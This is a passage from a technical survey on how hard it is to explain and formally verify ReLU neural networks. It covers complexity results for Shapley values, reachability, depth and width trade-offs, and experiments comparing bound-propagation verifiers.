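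The theorem also limits what an auditor can gain by flattening a deep network. Suppose a fast program could turn every 36-layer network into an equivalent 6-layer one, with both meeting the restriction on weights. Then the query would be no harder to answer for the deep network than for the shallow one, which contradicts the theorem. Assuming again that the levels differ, the two-hidden-layer versions of Brunck and colleagues must therefore sometimes be enormous, take too long to find, or need very long weights.

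When flattening a deep network takes little computation, an auditor can flatten it first, so its depth adds little computation to the audit. A shallow network that computes the same function has a real advantage when it is reasonably small but hard to derive from the deep one. A developer might happen to find such a network by training it directly.

### The knowledge compilation map

Researchers had already studied the trade-off between compactness and fast answers for logical formulas in work on knowledge compilation, which converts a formula once into a format that makes later queries fast. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) compares these formats by how compactly they represent functions and by which queries a program can answer in polynomial time.

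One of the formats is decomposable negation normal form, or DNNF. A DNNF formula is built from "and", "or" and "not", and the parts of any "and" share no variables (*Compiling Possibilistic Networks*, 2012). A program can quickly determine whether such a formula can ever be true, because it can check each part of an "and" separately. Counting the inputs that make it true is harder, because the branches of an "or" may overlap. For the rule "savings or a clean record", two of the four possible applicants have savings and two have a clean record, but adding these numbers counts the applicant with both twice.

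A stricter format, d-DNNF, requires that no two branches of an "or" can be true together. The rule becomes "savings, or no savings and a clean record", which gives the correct count of 2 + 1 = 3. This requirement makes counting fast but can make the formula larger. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) describes this difference in size as a succinctness gap, and notes that general-purpose solvers can sometimes beat methods that first convert the formula to such a format.

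Depth alone does not determine which queries are fast, so the analogy only partly supports the expectation that a compact deep network will allow fewer fast queries than a larger shallow one. A decision diagram can have forty tests along one path, and a single pass through it still finds the minimum change. The diagram is easy to query because no path repeats a test. A formula in conjunctive normal form has only two levels, an "and" of several "or"s, yet deciding whether it can be true is NP-complete.

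Limiting a network to one hidden layer is also a structural rule, but the document network shows that it is not enough to make the minimum-change query fast. The map therefore supports the general point that compactness can make queries slower, but it does not show that each extra layer slows them further.

### Shapley values and narrow networks

Width matters more than depth for another kind of explanation, the Shapley value, which scores how much one input feature contributed to one output. To calculate it, a program fixes the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each fact on the expected output. If all 16 loan applicants are equally likely, the refused applicant's values are about −0.36 for her lack of income, −0.28 for her lack of savings, +0.14 for her clean record and +0.06 for her home. They add up to about −0.44, which is her own result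 of zero minus the average approval rate of 7/16.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied how hard it is to compute SHAP values exactly for binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all +1 or −1. They proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer, so limiting the depth does not help. If the width is fixed instead, an algorithm can compute the values in polynomial time at any depth, although the polynomial's exponent may grow with the width.

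This works because each neuron in a binarized network only counts how many of its inputs match the signs of its weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches its threshold. Suppose the first hidden layer has three neurons, each with a threshold of four. A program can read the features one at a time while keeping three tallies, each of which can stop at four. However many features there are, the tallies have at most 5³ = 125 combinations, and the program only needs to record how often each one arises. The final tallies determine the layer's three outputs, so the rest of the network receives one of at most eight patterns, and each later layer turns one pattern into another.

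Marzouk and colleagues express this with tensor networks, which are collections of small numerical tables joined by shared indices. They convert each layer into such tables and, starting from the last layer, combine them into a chain with one table per input feature. The conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ times a polynomial in the depth and the number of features, where W is the width. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if both R and W are kept small.

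At equal size, this bound is lower for the deeper network. With thresholds of four, sixty neurons give Rᵂ = 64 when arranged in twenty layers of three, and about 10¹⁸ in two layers of thirty. Barceló and colleagues reach a different ranking, but the results are compatible because they concern different queries and different kinds of network. They also let the width grow without limit, which makes this method slow. Rᵂ describes only one algorithm, so a faster one might exist for some wide networks.

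The claim that width is the bottleneck also depends on the weights being simple. With weights of many digits, even one tally can take exponentially many values. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that minimum change required is NP-complete even for an ensemble (a group of models that vote) of just two linear models. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. One model can check that the total is at least the target and the other that it is at most the target, so both accept only an exact match. Such an ensemble amounts to a network with one hidden layer of two on-off neurons, so minimum change required can be hard to compute even for a network this narrow and shallow.

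Bassan and colleagues found a pattern closer to the binarized result in ensembles of decision trees. For several kinds of explanation, the computation needed grows roughly as the number of leaves per tree raised to the number of trees. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves, while a hundred trees with three leaves each have more than 10⁴⁷. They therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. A tree's depth is the number of questions on a path rather than the number of hidden layers, but in both kinds of model, parts that work in parallel multiply the possible combinations.

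Few practical networks are narrow enough to benefit. With a hundred neurons per layer and thresholds of four, Rᵂ is about 10⁶⁰. People usually estimate Shapley values by running the network on a sample of inputs, which introduces a sampling error that an exact calculation would avoid. Depth then affects computation time mainly by making each run slower.

### Which inputs the question covers

The queries so far cover every combination of facts, including ones no applicant could have. If the lender also asked for age and years of employment, a sufficient reason would have to hold even for a twenty-year-old with thirty years in work. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that use a second model, called a detector, to exclude unrealistic inputs. They proved that the difficulty of explaining a decision then depends mainly on the detector. For a decision tree alone,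 a program can find a sufficient reason with no unnecessary facts in polynomial time, but with a complex enough detector the problem becomes NP-hard. Recognizing realistic inputs is often harder than the original classification, so a lender who chooses a shallow network because its decisions are easier to explain may still need a deep network as the detector.

If a question is about a model's decisions in general, restricting it to real records can also make depth almost irrelevant. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of features that usually determines the decision across a fixed dataset. For each record, they find the other records with the same values for those features and measure how often the model gives them the same decision. Adding a feature never lowers the average of these rates, so a program can start with all the features and remove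 any that aren't needed to keep the average at or above a chosen level. The program needs to run the model only once per record, whatever the model's depth.

This method fails for a single decision because fixing another feature can make the decision less certain. The refused loan applicant's chance of refusal is 9/16 when nothing is known about her, and it falls to 6/16 once her clean record is known. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard for one decision of a neural network, even when the dataset is fixed.

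The general question takes less computation to answer, but its guarantee covers only the dataset. When records contain many features, most records may match no other record on even a moderate number of selected features. The score is then close to its maximum because most records are compared only with themselves, and the selected features may have little to do with how the network decides.

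## Theoretical results on certifying a network

An authority that certifies a network may want a guarantee covering every input within some range. Producing one can take far more computation than explaining a single decision, such as one applicant's refused loan. The difference depends on the network's depth, its width and its number of inputs. Restricting only the depth, or only the width, does not make the computation manageable in general.

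### Verification as a yes-or-no question

Theorists usually study verification as a reachability problem, which means deciding whether any permitted input to a network leads to an output in a given set. Linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the set of outputs. To check the claim that the zigzag network outputs at least 0.8 whenever x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, a program determines whether any x in that interval gives an output below 0.8. The claim is true exactly when no such x exists.

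Reachability is in NP because a short hint is enough to confirm a "yes". *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses a list of which neurons are switched on as the hint. The list determines whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its weighted sum through unchanged, so the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming can find a suitable input, or rule one out, in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues had earlier used the input itself as the hint, but they did not show that it could always be written with a manageable number of digits, a gap that Sälzer and Lange's argument fills.

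For a tiny network, a program can try every combination of on and off neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The count depends only on the number of neurons, so this method gives a shallow network no advantage over a deep one of the same size.

### A logic puzzle in one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange also prove that reachability is NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition joins three statements or their negations with "or".

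Take three statements a, b and c, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and two conditions: "a or b or c" and "not a, or b, or not c". The document network in the previous section accepted only yes-or-no inputs. Here an input may be any number from 0 to 1, so the network must also rule out half-true statements. It does this with two neurons per statement:

ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2)

This sum is 0.5 when a is 0 or 1, and smaller in between. Each condition gets one neuron, which outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. For the first condition, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b − c). The network adds the outputs of the statement neurons and subtracts those of the condition neurons.

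The output can reach 1.5 only if every statement is fully true or fully false and both conditions hold. It is 1.5 when a is true and the others are false, 0.5 when a and c are true and b is false, because the second condition fails, and 1 when a is half true and the others are true. This eight-neuron network can therefore output 1.5 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with n statements and m conditions needs 2n + m neurons, all in one layer. A program that verified every such network quickly could also solve every problem in NP quickly.

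An authority can check a reported failure by running the network once on the input that caused it. But unless every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof, which researchers doubt, some safe networks with one hidden layer have no short proof of safety.

Simplifying the network in other ways doesn't remove the difficulty either. Sälzer and Lange prove, using networks with several layers, that reachability remains NP-hard when each neuron has at most two inputs, and also when all weights and biases come from a set of three values (one negative, zero and one positive). Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is hard whatever set of inputs is permitted, as long as the set has some interior.

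### Counting pieces when there are few inputs

The puzzle network needs one input per statement, but a network that controls a machine may read only a few measurements. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with few inputs. A program can list every linear region of such a network and check each one.

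Suppose the network has d inputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. Each neuron in the first layer splits the input space along a flat boundary, and n boundaries create at most about nᵈ pieces. Within each piece, the first layer is linear, so the second-layer neurons also split the piece along flat boundaries, into up to about nᵈ smaller pieces. Each further hidden layer can multiply the number of pieces by up to about nᵈ. The network is linear within each final piece, and linear programming can find its largest output there.

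For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the whole procedure takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the network. Froese and colleagues count the output as a layer, so they write the exponent as (ℓ − 1)d for ℓ layers. With 100 neurons per layer and five inputs, n^(hd) is 10¹⁰ for one hidden layer and 10³⁰ for three.

These figures are rough. The binomial formula gives the exact maximum number of regions for a single hidden layer, which is about 79 million. Three layers can have at most the cube of that, about 5 × 10²³. At a million regions per second, checking 79 million regions takes 79 seconds, and checking 5 × 10²³ takes about 16 billion years.

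The three-layer network also has three times as many neurons. A single layer of 300 neurons can have about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions. If the two networks instead have the same number of parameters, about 20,900, the single layer has almost 3,000 neurons and at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ regions. The deep network's upper limit on regions is much higher in both comparisons.

A trained network may have far fewer linear regions than the theoretical maximum. If Hanin and Rolnick's region counts hold more widely, a deep network of 300 neurons would have roughly as many regions to check as a shallow one of the same size, but someone verifying a network cannot assume this in advance.

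### Why no algorithm scales much better

Froese and colleagues show that listing the regions is essentially the best possible general method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of statements.

For a single hidden layer, their proof hides a choice among many options inside each input. Suppose a manager wants a team with one person from each of three departments, and every two members must have worked together before. The candidates have these numbers:

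- First department: 1 and 2
- Second department: 4 and 8
- Third department: 13 and 21

The network has one input per department. For each input, it produces a narrow spike of height 1 at each candidate's number. For every pair who have worked together, it produces another spike of height 1 where the two departments' inputs add up to the sum of the pair's numbers. For example, if candidates 1 and 4 have worked together, it produces a spike where the first two inputs add up to 5. The numbers form a Sidon set, which means that no two pairs have the same sum.

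The output is the total height of all the spikes. With three people and three pairs, it reaches 6 if a suitable team exists and never exceeds 5 otherwise. Each spike takes three neurons, and all the neurons fit in one hidden layer.

Finding such a team is a version of the clique problem from the previous section. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to find one grows at least as fast as the number of candidates raised to a power proportional to the team's size. The network has one input per team member, so the exponent in the worst-case time to verify it likewise grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for depth when the number of inputs stays fixed.

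The word "essentially" allows for a smaller exponent. The hypothesis rules out one that grows like the square root of d, but not one that is half or a tenth of hd. Halving the exponent would turn 10³⁰ steps into 10¹⁵, which a large computer could manage. The result therefore describes how the computation grows, but does not show that any particular network is infeasible to certify.

### What a second hidden layer changes

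The simplest verification question is whether a network's output can ever be positive. Froese and colleagues prove that for a network with h hidden layers, this question is at least as hard as level h of the W-hierarchy when the parameter is the number of inputs. In their construction for two or more layers, the first hidden layer turns each input into a choice, much as in the team example, and each later layer computes one round of "and"s or "or"s. Even with one hidden layer, estimating the largest output to within any guaranteed factor is just as hard, because the estimate would show whether the maximum is positive.

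The lower bound rises by one level with each hidden layer, whereas Barceló and colleagues needed dozens of layers to guarantee a harder query. However, the positivity question could already be as hard for one hidden layer as for two, because the best upper bound that Froese and colleagues give for one hidden layer is the class W[P], which contains every numbered level of the hierarchy.

Other questions do become harder when a network has a second hidden layer. In the table, "hard" means not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, under the usual assumption about the W-hierarchy.

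| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output always zero? | polynomial | hard |
| Is the function convex? | polynomial | hard |
| Do different inputs always give different outputs? | fixed-parameter tractable | hard |
| Can the output be positive? | hard | hard |
| How steep can the function be? | hard | hard |

The polynomial entries rely on each neuron in a single hidden layer making an unbroken crease of constant sharpness. To test whether the function is convex, meaning that it never bends downward, a program groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks that their combined crease bends upward. If the output is always zero, the creases in each group must cancel out. In a deeper network, a crease can stop or change sharpness partway along, so these checks no longer determine whether the function is convex or always zero.

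When a developer replaces one network with another, an auditor can use the zero test to check that the two compute the same function. The auditor subtracts one network from the other and tests whether the difference is always zero. If both networks have one hidden layer, so does their difference, and the check takes polynomial time. If either has two, no fast method exists in general. There is also no fast general method for deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has an exact one-hidden-layer equivalent.

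The third question in the table is whether a network is injective, which matters when someone needs to recover the input from the output. For a single ReLU layer, Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove that deciding this is coNP-complete in general but takes only about (d + 1)ᵈ steps, times a polynomial, for d inputs. With five inputs, that factor is 7,776, regardless of the number of neurons.

The algorithm looks for a region where the active neurons compute fewer than d independent combinations of the inputs, so the input can move in some direction without changing the output. It repeatedly chooses a neuron to treat as active. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, guarantees that it needs to consider at most d + 1 candidates for each choice. After at most d choices, it either finds such a region or can abandon that branch.

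This method fails with an extra layer because checking whether the network is injective can then require checking whether another network's output f(x) is ever positive. Froese and colleagues show this by building a network that passes its original inputs x through unchanged and adds one more input, t. As t increases, the corresponding output rises, falls over an interval of width f(x), and rises again. If f(x) is never positive, the output never falls and the network is injective. If f(x) is positive for some x, two values of t give the same output for that x, so the network is not injective.

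Depth isn't always an obstacle. In an input-convex network, every weight after the first layer is zero or positive. Froese and colleagues show that, for these networks, a program can find the steepest response to any single input feature in polynomial time, regardless of the number of layers. However, the sign restriction means the network can represent only convex functions.

### Many variables in one number

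Froese and colleagues also prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input when depth is unlimited, but their construction uses wide layers. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked how narrow a deep network must be before verification becomes easy.

Verification is easy at width 1. With one input and one neuron per layer, the function never changes direction, so each neuron crosses its threshold at most once and adds at most one bend. A thousand layers therefore produce at most 1,001 linear pieces. At width 2, a network that repeats the tent map doubles the number of pieces with every layer. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete at width 4, even for a single input between 0 and 1.

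Their network stores a list of true and false statements in that one input. The input is a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for each true statement and 3 for each false one. For example, if the first of two statements is true and the second is false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

A ReLU network can extract these digits because there is a gap between them. Its output changes continuously with its input, so it cannot compute the first digit of an ordinary binary number, which switches from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2. In the base-4 code, a number starting with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a number starting with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network computes a function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises to 3 between 1/2 and 3/4, where there are no valid codes, and stays at 3 after that.

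The network reads the first digit of 7/16, multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit. This leaves 7/4 − 1 = 3/4, the code for the second statement alone. The network then puts the digit back at the end, which gives 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Repeating these steps restores 7/16, so the network can read the list again for the next condition.

A second neuron stores a flag, which the network sets to 3/4 at the start of each condition and reduces by 3/4 as soon as it reads a digit that satisfies the condition. The network shrinks the flags of earlier conditions so that they do not interfere. It outputs 0 for a valid code exactly when all the conditions hold. For example, with the conditions "first or not second" and "not first or second", the input 7/16 satisfies only the first, so the final output is 3/4. The input 5/16, which makes both statements true, gives 0.

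One more neuron for intermediate calculations brings the width to three. For a puzzle with 100 statements and 400 conditions, Sälzer and Lange's construction puts 600 neurons side by side, while the three-neuron-wide network needs a number of layers proportional to 100 × 400.

The fourth neuron handles inputs that are not valid codes, such as 0.6. Bournez and colleagues designed a map of width 2 that, when repeated n times, outputs zero only for inputs very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. The fourth neuron carries the map's result through the rest of the network, so an invalid input cannot pass as a solution. The complexity of verification at widths 2 and 3 is still unknown for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1. If only valid codes count as inputs, verification is NP-complete at width 3, and only width 2 remains open.

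Marzouk and colleagues could compute Shapley values quickly for narrow binarized networks of any depth. This is consistent with the result above because a neuron in a binarized network outputs only +1 or −1, whereas a ReLU neuron can output a number of any length. A narrow network is therefore easy to analyze only if its neurons also carry little information.

The width-4 result depends on exact arithmetic. A standard double-precision number holds 53 binary digits, and each base-4 digit takes up two of them, so a single number can store at most 26 statements. A computer can quickly try all 67 million combinations. A 32-bit input between 0 and 1 has only about a billion possible values, and a program could run a network of moderate depth on all of them. The result rules out a general checking method based on narrowness, but it does not mean that real networks with one input are hard to check.

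### Repeating a block

A small network can also run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, as when a controller responds to the results of its own actions. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that a repeated ReLU block of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Three of its four values hold the tape, the machine's state and intermediate results, again in base-4 digits. The fourth permanently flags any input found to contain an invalid digit.

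They then ask whether the block can reach a given set of outputs within a time limit, starting from somewhere in a given box of inputs. How hard this is depends on the limit:

- If the number of repetitions is at most comparable to the size of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, the question is NEXP-complete. Thirty binary digits can stand for a billion repetitions, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, whether or not P equals NP.
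- With no limit, the question is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

Repeating the block adds no parameters, so the network is extremely compact. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for certification grows with depth or the number of steps rather than with width. This is true of their narrow networks, but the logic puzzle shows that width can make verification just as hard in a network with one hidden layer and many inputs. Bournez and colleagues also extend the NP-completeness result to smooth activation functions, at width 6 and with a small tolerance for error.

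### Verifying the same function in two forms

The versions of the ten-fold zigzag with one, two, five and ten hidden layers all compute the same function. With one input, the enumeration formula n^(hd) becomes nʰ, which gives 1,024 for every version (1,024¹, 32², 4⁵ and 2¹⁰). The deep network has far fewer parameters, so each run takes less arithmetic, but a program that checks every piece has as many pieces to check as in the shallow network.

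Any ReLU network with one input has an exact equivalent with one hidden layer. A program can verify this shallow network in time polynomial in its size, but verifying the original deep network is NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, converting a deep network to the shallow form must therefore sometimes take more than polynomial time, often because the resulting network is so large.

Some proofs don't require checking every piece. Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the zigzag's output stays between 0 and 1 whenever its input does. In the ten-layer version, she can prove this for a single fold by checking its two pieces, then apply the same argument ten times. The method would still work if every fold had its peak in a different place, but she would have to check 20 pieces. In the shallow version, she has to check the output at all 1,023 bends and both ends unless she notices the regular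 pattern.

The shortcut works because each layer preserves a simple range. Tracking only these ranges from layer to layer takes polynomial time, so unless P equals NP, this method cannot resolve every question about the width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues.

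## Experiments with verification tools

Most verification programs use bound propagation, which tracks the range of each layer's values. The hardness theorems describe worst cases, while experiments test these programs on networks that people have built. In those experiments, the bounding method and the network's weights affect the programs' performance at least as much as the network's depth does.

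### Three ways to bound an output

One fold of the zigzag is y = 2a − 4b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). As x increases from 0.4 to 0.6, y rises from 0.8 to 1 and falls back to 0.8, so its true range is 0.8 to 1.

Interval bound propagation keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Here a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0 and 0.1. The method therefore gives 2a − 4b a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and an upper bound of 1.2 − 0 = 1.2. This range is four times as wide as the true range because the lower bound combines a = 0.4 with b = 0.1, which no single input produces together.

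*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes each range by its center and radius. A layer multiplies the center by its weights and the radius by the absolute values of its weights, so opposite effects never cancel in the radius. In the paper's illustration, a small network always scores the correct class at least 0.3 above the wrong one, but the interval bounds allow the wrong class to score up to 0.6 higher, so the method fails to prove that the network is robust.

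Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Since x is positive, a is simply x. Neuron b is unstable, meaning that it is off for some of the permitted inputs and on for others. Its graph is a bent line, which the program encloses in a triangle with three edges:

- b ≥ 0
- b ≥ x − 0.5
- b ≤ 0.5(x − 0.4)

If a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the top edge is u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this edge gives y ≥ 2x − 2(x − 0.4) = 0.8, which is exact. The two lower edges together give y ≤ 1, which is also exact, but using both requires solving a linear program. Faster methods keep only one lower edge, and either choice gives y ≤ 1.2. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) explains how these methods handle networks with more layers. They start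 from the output and replace each layer's values with their linear bounds until only the input remains.

Suppose an engineer needs to prove that y never exceeds 1.1. The fast linear bound of 1.2 is too loose to prove this, so the program uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases. If b is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = 2x, so y is at most 1. If b is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 2 − 2x, so y is also at most 1. The claim holds in both cases, so it is true.

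In a larger network, each case may contain more unstable neurons, so the program keeps splitting. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) uses a branch-and-bound program that always works next on the case with the lowest lower bound. The program estimates which unstable neuron's split would improve that bound most, and it discards any case that cannot contain the minimum. With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Stable neurons never need splitting, and Mao and colleagues report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and input ranges researchers typically study.

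### The zigzag in four networks

The ten-fold zigzag shows how much these bounds can differ between networks that compute the same function. At x = 2/3, each fold returns its input, because 2 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/6 = 2/3. Both of the fold's neurons are on, so its slope is 2 − 4 = −2. If the input can vary by r in either direction, the output of one fold varies by 2r. Interval bounds add 2r and 4r instead of subtracting them, which gives 6r, three times the true variation.

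The next layer widens this range by another factor of three. After ten layers, the interval bounds are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times too wide. If r is 10⁻⁸, the true output stays within about 0.00001 of 2/3, while the interval bounds allow anything from 0.06 to 1.27.

In the version with one hidden layer, 683 of the 1,024 neurons are active at x = 2/3. One contributes a slope of 1,024, and the other 682 contribute slopes of 2,048 with alternating signs, which cancel. Interval bounds add the absolute values of these slopes, so they are 1,365 times too wide.

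This comparison makes the deep network look worse than it usually is, because the input 2/3 is its worst case. Every fold then receives a value above 1/2, so both of its neurons are on. At x = 2047/2048, only the first fold has both neurons on. The table shows how many times too wide the interval bounds are for each of the four versions of the zigzag on very small input ranges.

| Hidden layers | At x = 2/3 | At x = 2047/2048 | Average over all inputs |
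|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,365 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 1,849 | 63 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 7 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3 | 1,024 |

The average is the same for all four, but the deep network's average comes largely from a few inputs with very wide bounds. The deep network's bounds are at most 243 times too wide for 62% of inputs, compared with only 12% for the shallow network.

Linear bounds are exact for both networks around x = 2/3 when the input range is small enough. No neuron is unstable, so the program replaces each ReLU with its weighted sum or with zero. In the ten-layer version, it simplifies 2x − 4(x − 1/2) to 2 − 2x before calculating any range, so the opposing x terms partly cancel.

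To do this, the program must already know which neurons are stable. If it uses interval bounds, the ten-layer version stays free of unstable neurons only when r is below about 1/60,000,000, while for the shallow version r can be as large as 1/3,072. Bunel and colleagues reduce this problem by computing both interval and linear bounds for the hidden layers and keeping the better ones.

The looseness also depends on how the weights express the function. For inputs between 0 and 1, a fold can equally be written as

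g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x).

Only one of these two neurons is active at a time, so their outputs don't need to cancel. A network of ten such folds has the same depth, width and number of parameters as before, and its interval bounds are exact for any input range that contains no bend.

A network with one hidden layer cannot match this, because each of its neurons stays on for all inputs on one side of its bend. Even if an engineer chooses the best side for each neuron, the interval bounds will be 512 times too wide on average. A deep version of this function is therefore the easiest to bound, although another deep version of the same size can be far worse than the shallow network.

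### Random weights

Mao and colleagues studied how tight interval bounds are when a network's weights are random, as they are before training, rather than chosen to suit the bounds. They measured tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width that interval bounds give. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and 0.01 means they are 100 times as wide as the exact range.

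The proofs concern deep linear networks, which have layers but no ReLUs. With one hidden layer of d neurons and weights drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, the tightness is about 1.25/√d. For 500 neurons it is 0.056, so the bounds are about 18 times too wide. This happens because each output sums d products with random signs, which largely cancel in the true range but not in the interval bounds.

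Adding layers compounds the looseness of interval bounds. With L layers of weights, the tightness is at most the value for a single hidden layer as wide as the network's narrowest layer, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). For example, the bounds will be about 25 times too wide for 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer, but at least 32,000 times too wide for the same neurons in ten hidden layers of 100. Scaling all the weights makes no difference, because it changes the interval bounds and the true range equally.

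Mao and colleagues measured the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. Tightness fell roughly with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. They measured tightness over input ranges so small that no neuron switches on or off within them. On a small trained network, this local measure differed from the exact one by at most about 2% for the range sizes they tried.

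This is the clearest evidence that a verification method performs worse on deeper networks of equal size. However, it covers only interval bounds, the loosest of the three methods, and weights that nobody would deploy.

### Wide networks against deep ones

Researchers have also timed verification programs on trained networks of different shapes. In an early report, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), Kuper, Katz and colleagues observed that deeper networks with many small layers were generally easier for their solver, Reluplex, than shallower networks with a few large layers. Reluplex postpones splitting a ReLU into cases for as long as possible.

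One possible explanation is that settling a neuron in an early layer narrows the range of every later neuron and may settle some of them too. In a network with a single hidden layer, no hidden neuron feeds another. But Kuper and colleagues mention the observation in only one sentence of a work-in-progress paper, attribute it to "initial experiments", and don't report network sizes, running times or the number of networks tested. They knew their solver well, but this is only weak evidence.

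Bunel and colleagues report how long verification programs took on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. BASE has three hidden layers and 3,172 ReLUs. WIDE has the same three layers but twice as many filters in the convolutional ones, giving it 6,244 ReLUs. DEEP has five hidden layers and 6,756 ReLUs. For each verification problem, each program had an hour to determine whether any permitted change to an image could make the network score a particular wrong class above the correct one.

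| Method | WIDE: mean time | WIDE: timeouts | DEEP: mean time | DEEP: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound, proximal bounds | 891 s | 18.0% | 385 s | 6.8% |
| Branch-and-bound, supergradient bounds | 920 s | 18.0% | 390 s | 7.2% |
| Branch-and-bound, older dual bounds | 1,049 s | 20.0% | 509 s | 9.6% |
| Branch-and-bound, Gurobi bounds | 2,912 s | 50.7% | 3,007 s | 54.0% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 3,119 s | 80.0% | 2,997 s | 73.6% |

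DEEP has more than twice as many ReLUs as BASE, but with the proximal bounds it took hardly longer than BASE's average of 369 seconds. The first three methods in the table approximate the linear relaxation on a graphics processor, and all of them took less than half as long on DEEP as on WIDE. Gurobi, a commercial program that solves each linear relaxation exactly, did slightly worse on DEEP than on WIDE.

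Branch-and-bound solved about half as many cases on DEEP whichever bounds it used. This saved no time with Gurobi, probably because each case took longer. Salman and colleagues found in separate experiments that the linear programs take longer to solve for neurons in later layers. The ranking of the two shapes therefore depends partly on the software and hardware.

WIDE and DEEP are also less alike than their ReLU counts suggest. Based on the layer sizes that Bunel and colleagues list, WIDE has about 215,000 parameters and DEEP about 55,000. Most of the difference comes from one fully connected layer, which receives 2,048 values in WIDE and 512 in DEEP. The test problems also differed. There were 300 for WIDE and 250 for DEEP, and the permitted change to the image varied between problems. If the problems for WIDE happened to be closer to the point where the network fails, they would have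 taken longer regardless of the network's depth.

### How loose the best linear bounds are

Salman and colleagues measured looseness instead of time. They asked how much a verifier could gain by using the full triangle, the best possible relaxation of a ReLU, for every neuron in the network. This meant solving one linear program for each neuron's lower bound and another for its upper bound. Their experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

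For each image, they found the largest change per pixel that the linear method could certify as harmless. They compared it with the smallest change at which an attack (a search for harmful inputs) fooled the network. The true limit lies between the two. The gap is the difference between them as a percentage of the attack's change, so a gap of 75% means the attack needed a change four times as large as the certified one.

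For normally trained convolutional networks on MNIST, the median gap grew from 53% to 60%, 63% and 69% as the width doubled three times. In a separate series of deeper networks, it grew from 55% to 79% when the number of convolutional layers doubled from two to four, which also doubled the width of a later layer. Adversarial training is a common defense that trains networks on inputs altered by attacks. For networks trained this way, doubling the depth left the gap at 36%.

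Their fully connected networks cover a wider range of depths at a fixed width of 100 neurons. The table shows the median gap with the best linear bounds.

| Training method | Two hidden layers | Nine hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 46% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 33% | 64% |
| For easier verification | 21% | 26% |

These figures support the expectation that depth loosens linear bounds, but the nine-layer networks also have 900 hidden neurons instead of 200. Neither this comparison nor the two convolutional series holds the total size fixed. Each figure also comes from only ten images. On CIFAR-10, the gap for normally trained networks rose from 39% to 52% and then fell to 33% as the width doubled twice, so differences of ten or fifteen percentage points may mean little.

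Salman and colleagues nevertheless give reasons to expect depth to matter. The triangle treats each neuron separately, so it loses some of the relationships between neurons in the same layer. It also loses some precision at every unstable neuron. Both problems can occur in a single hidden layer. In a network with several, a loose bound in an early layer also enlarges the triangles in later layers, which loosens the later bounds further.

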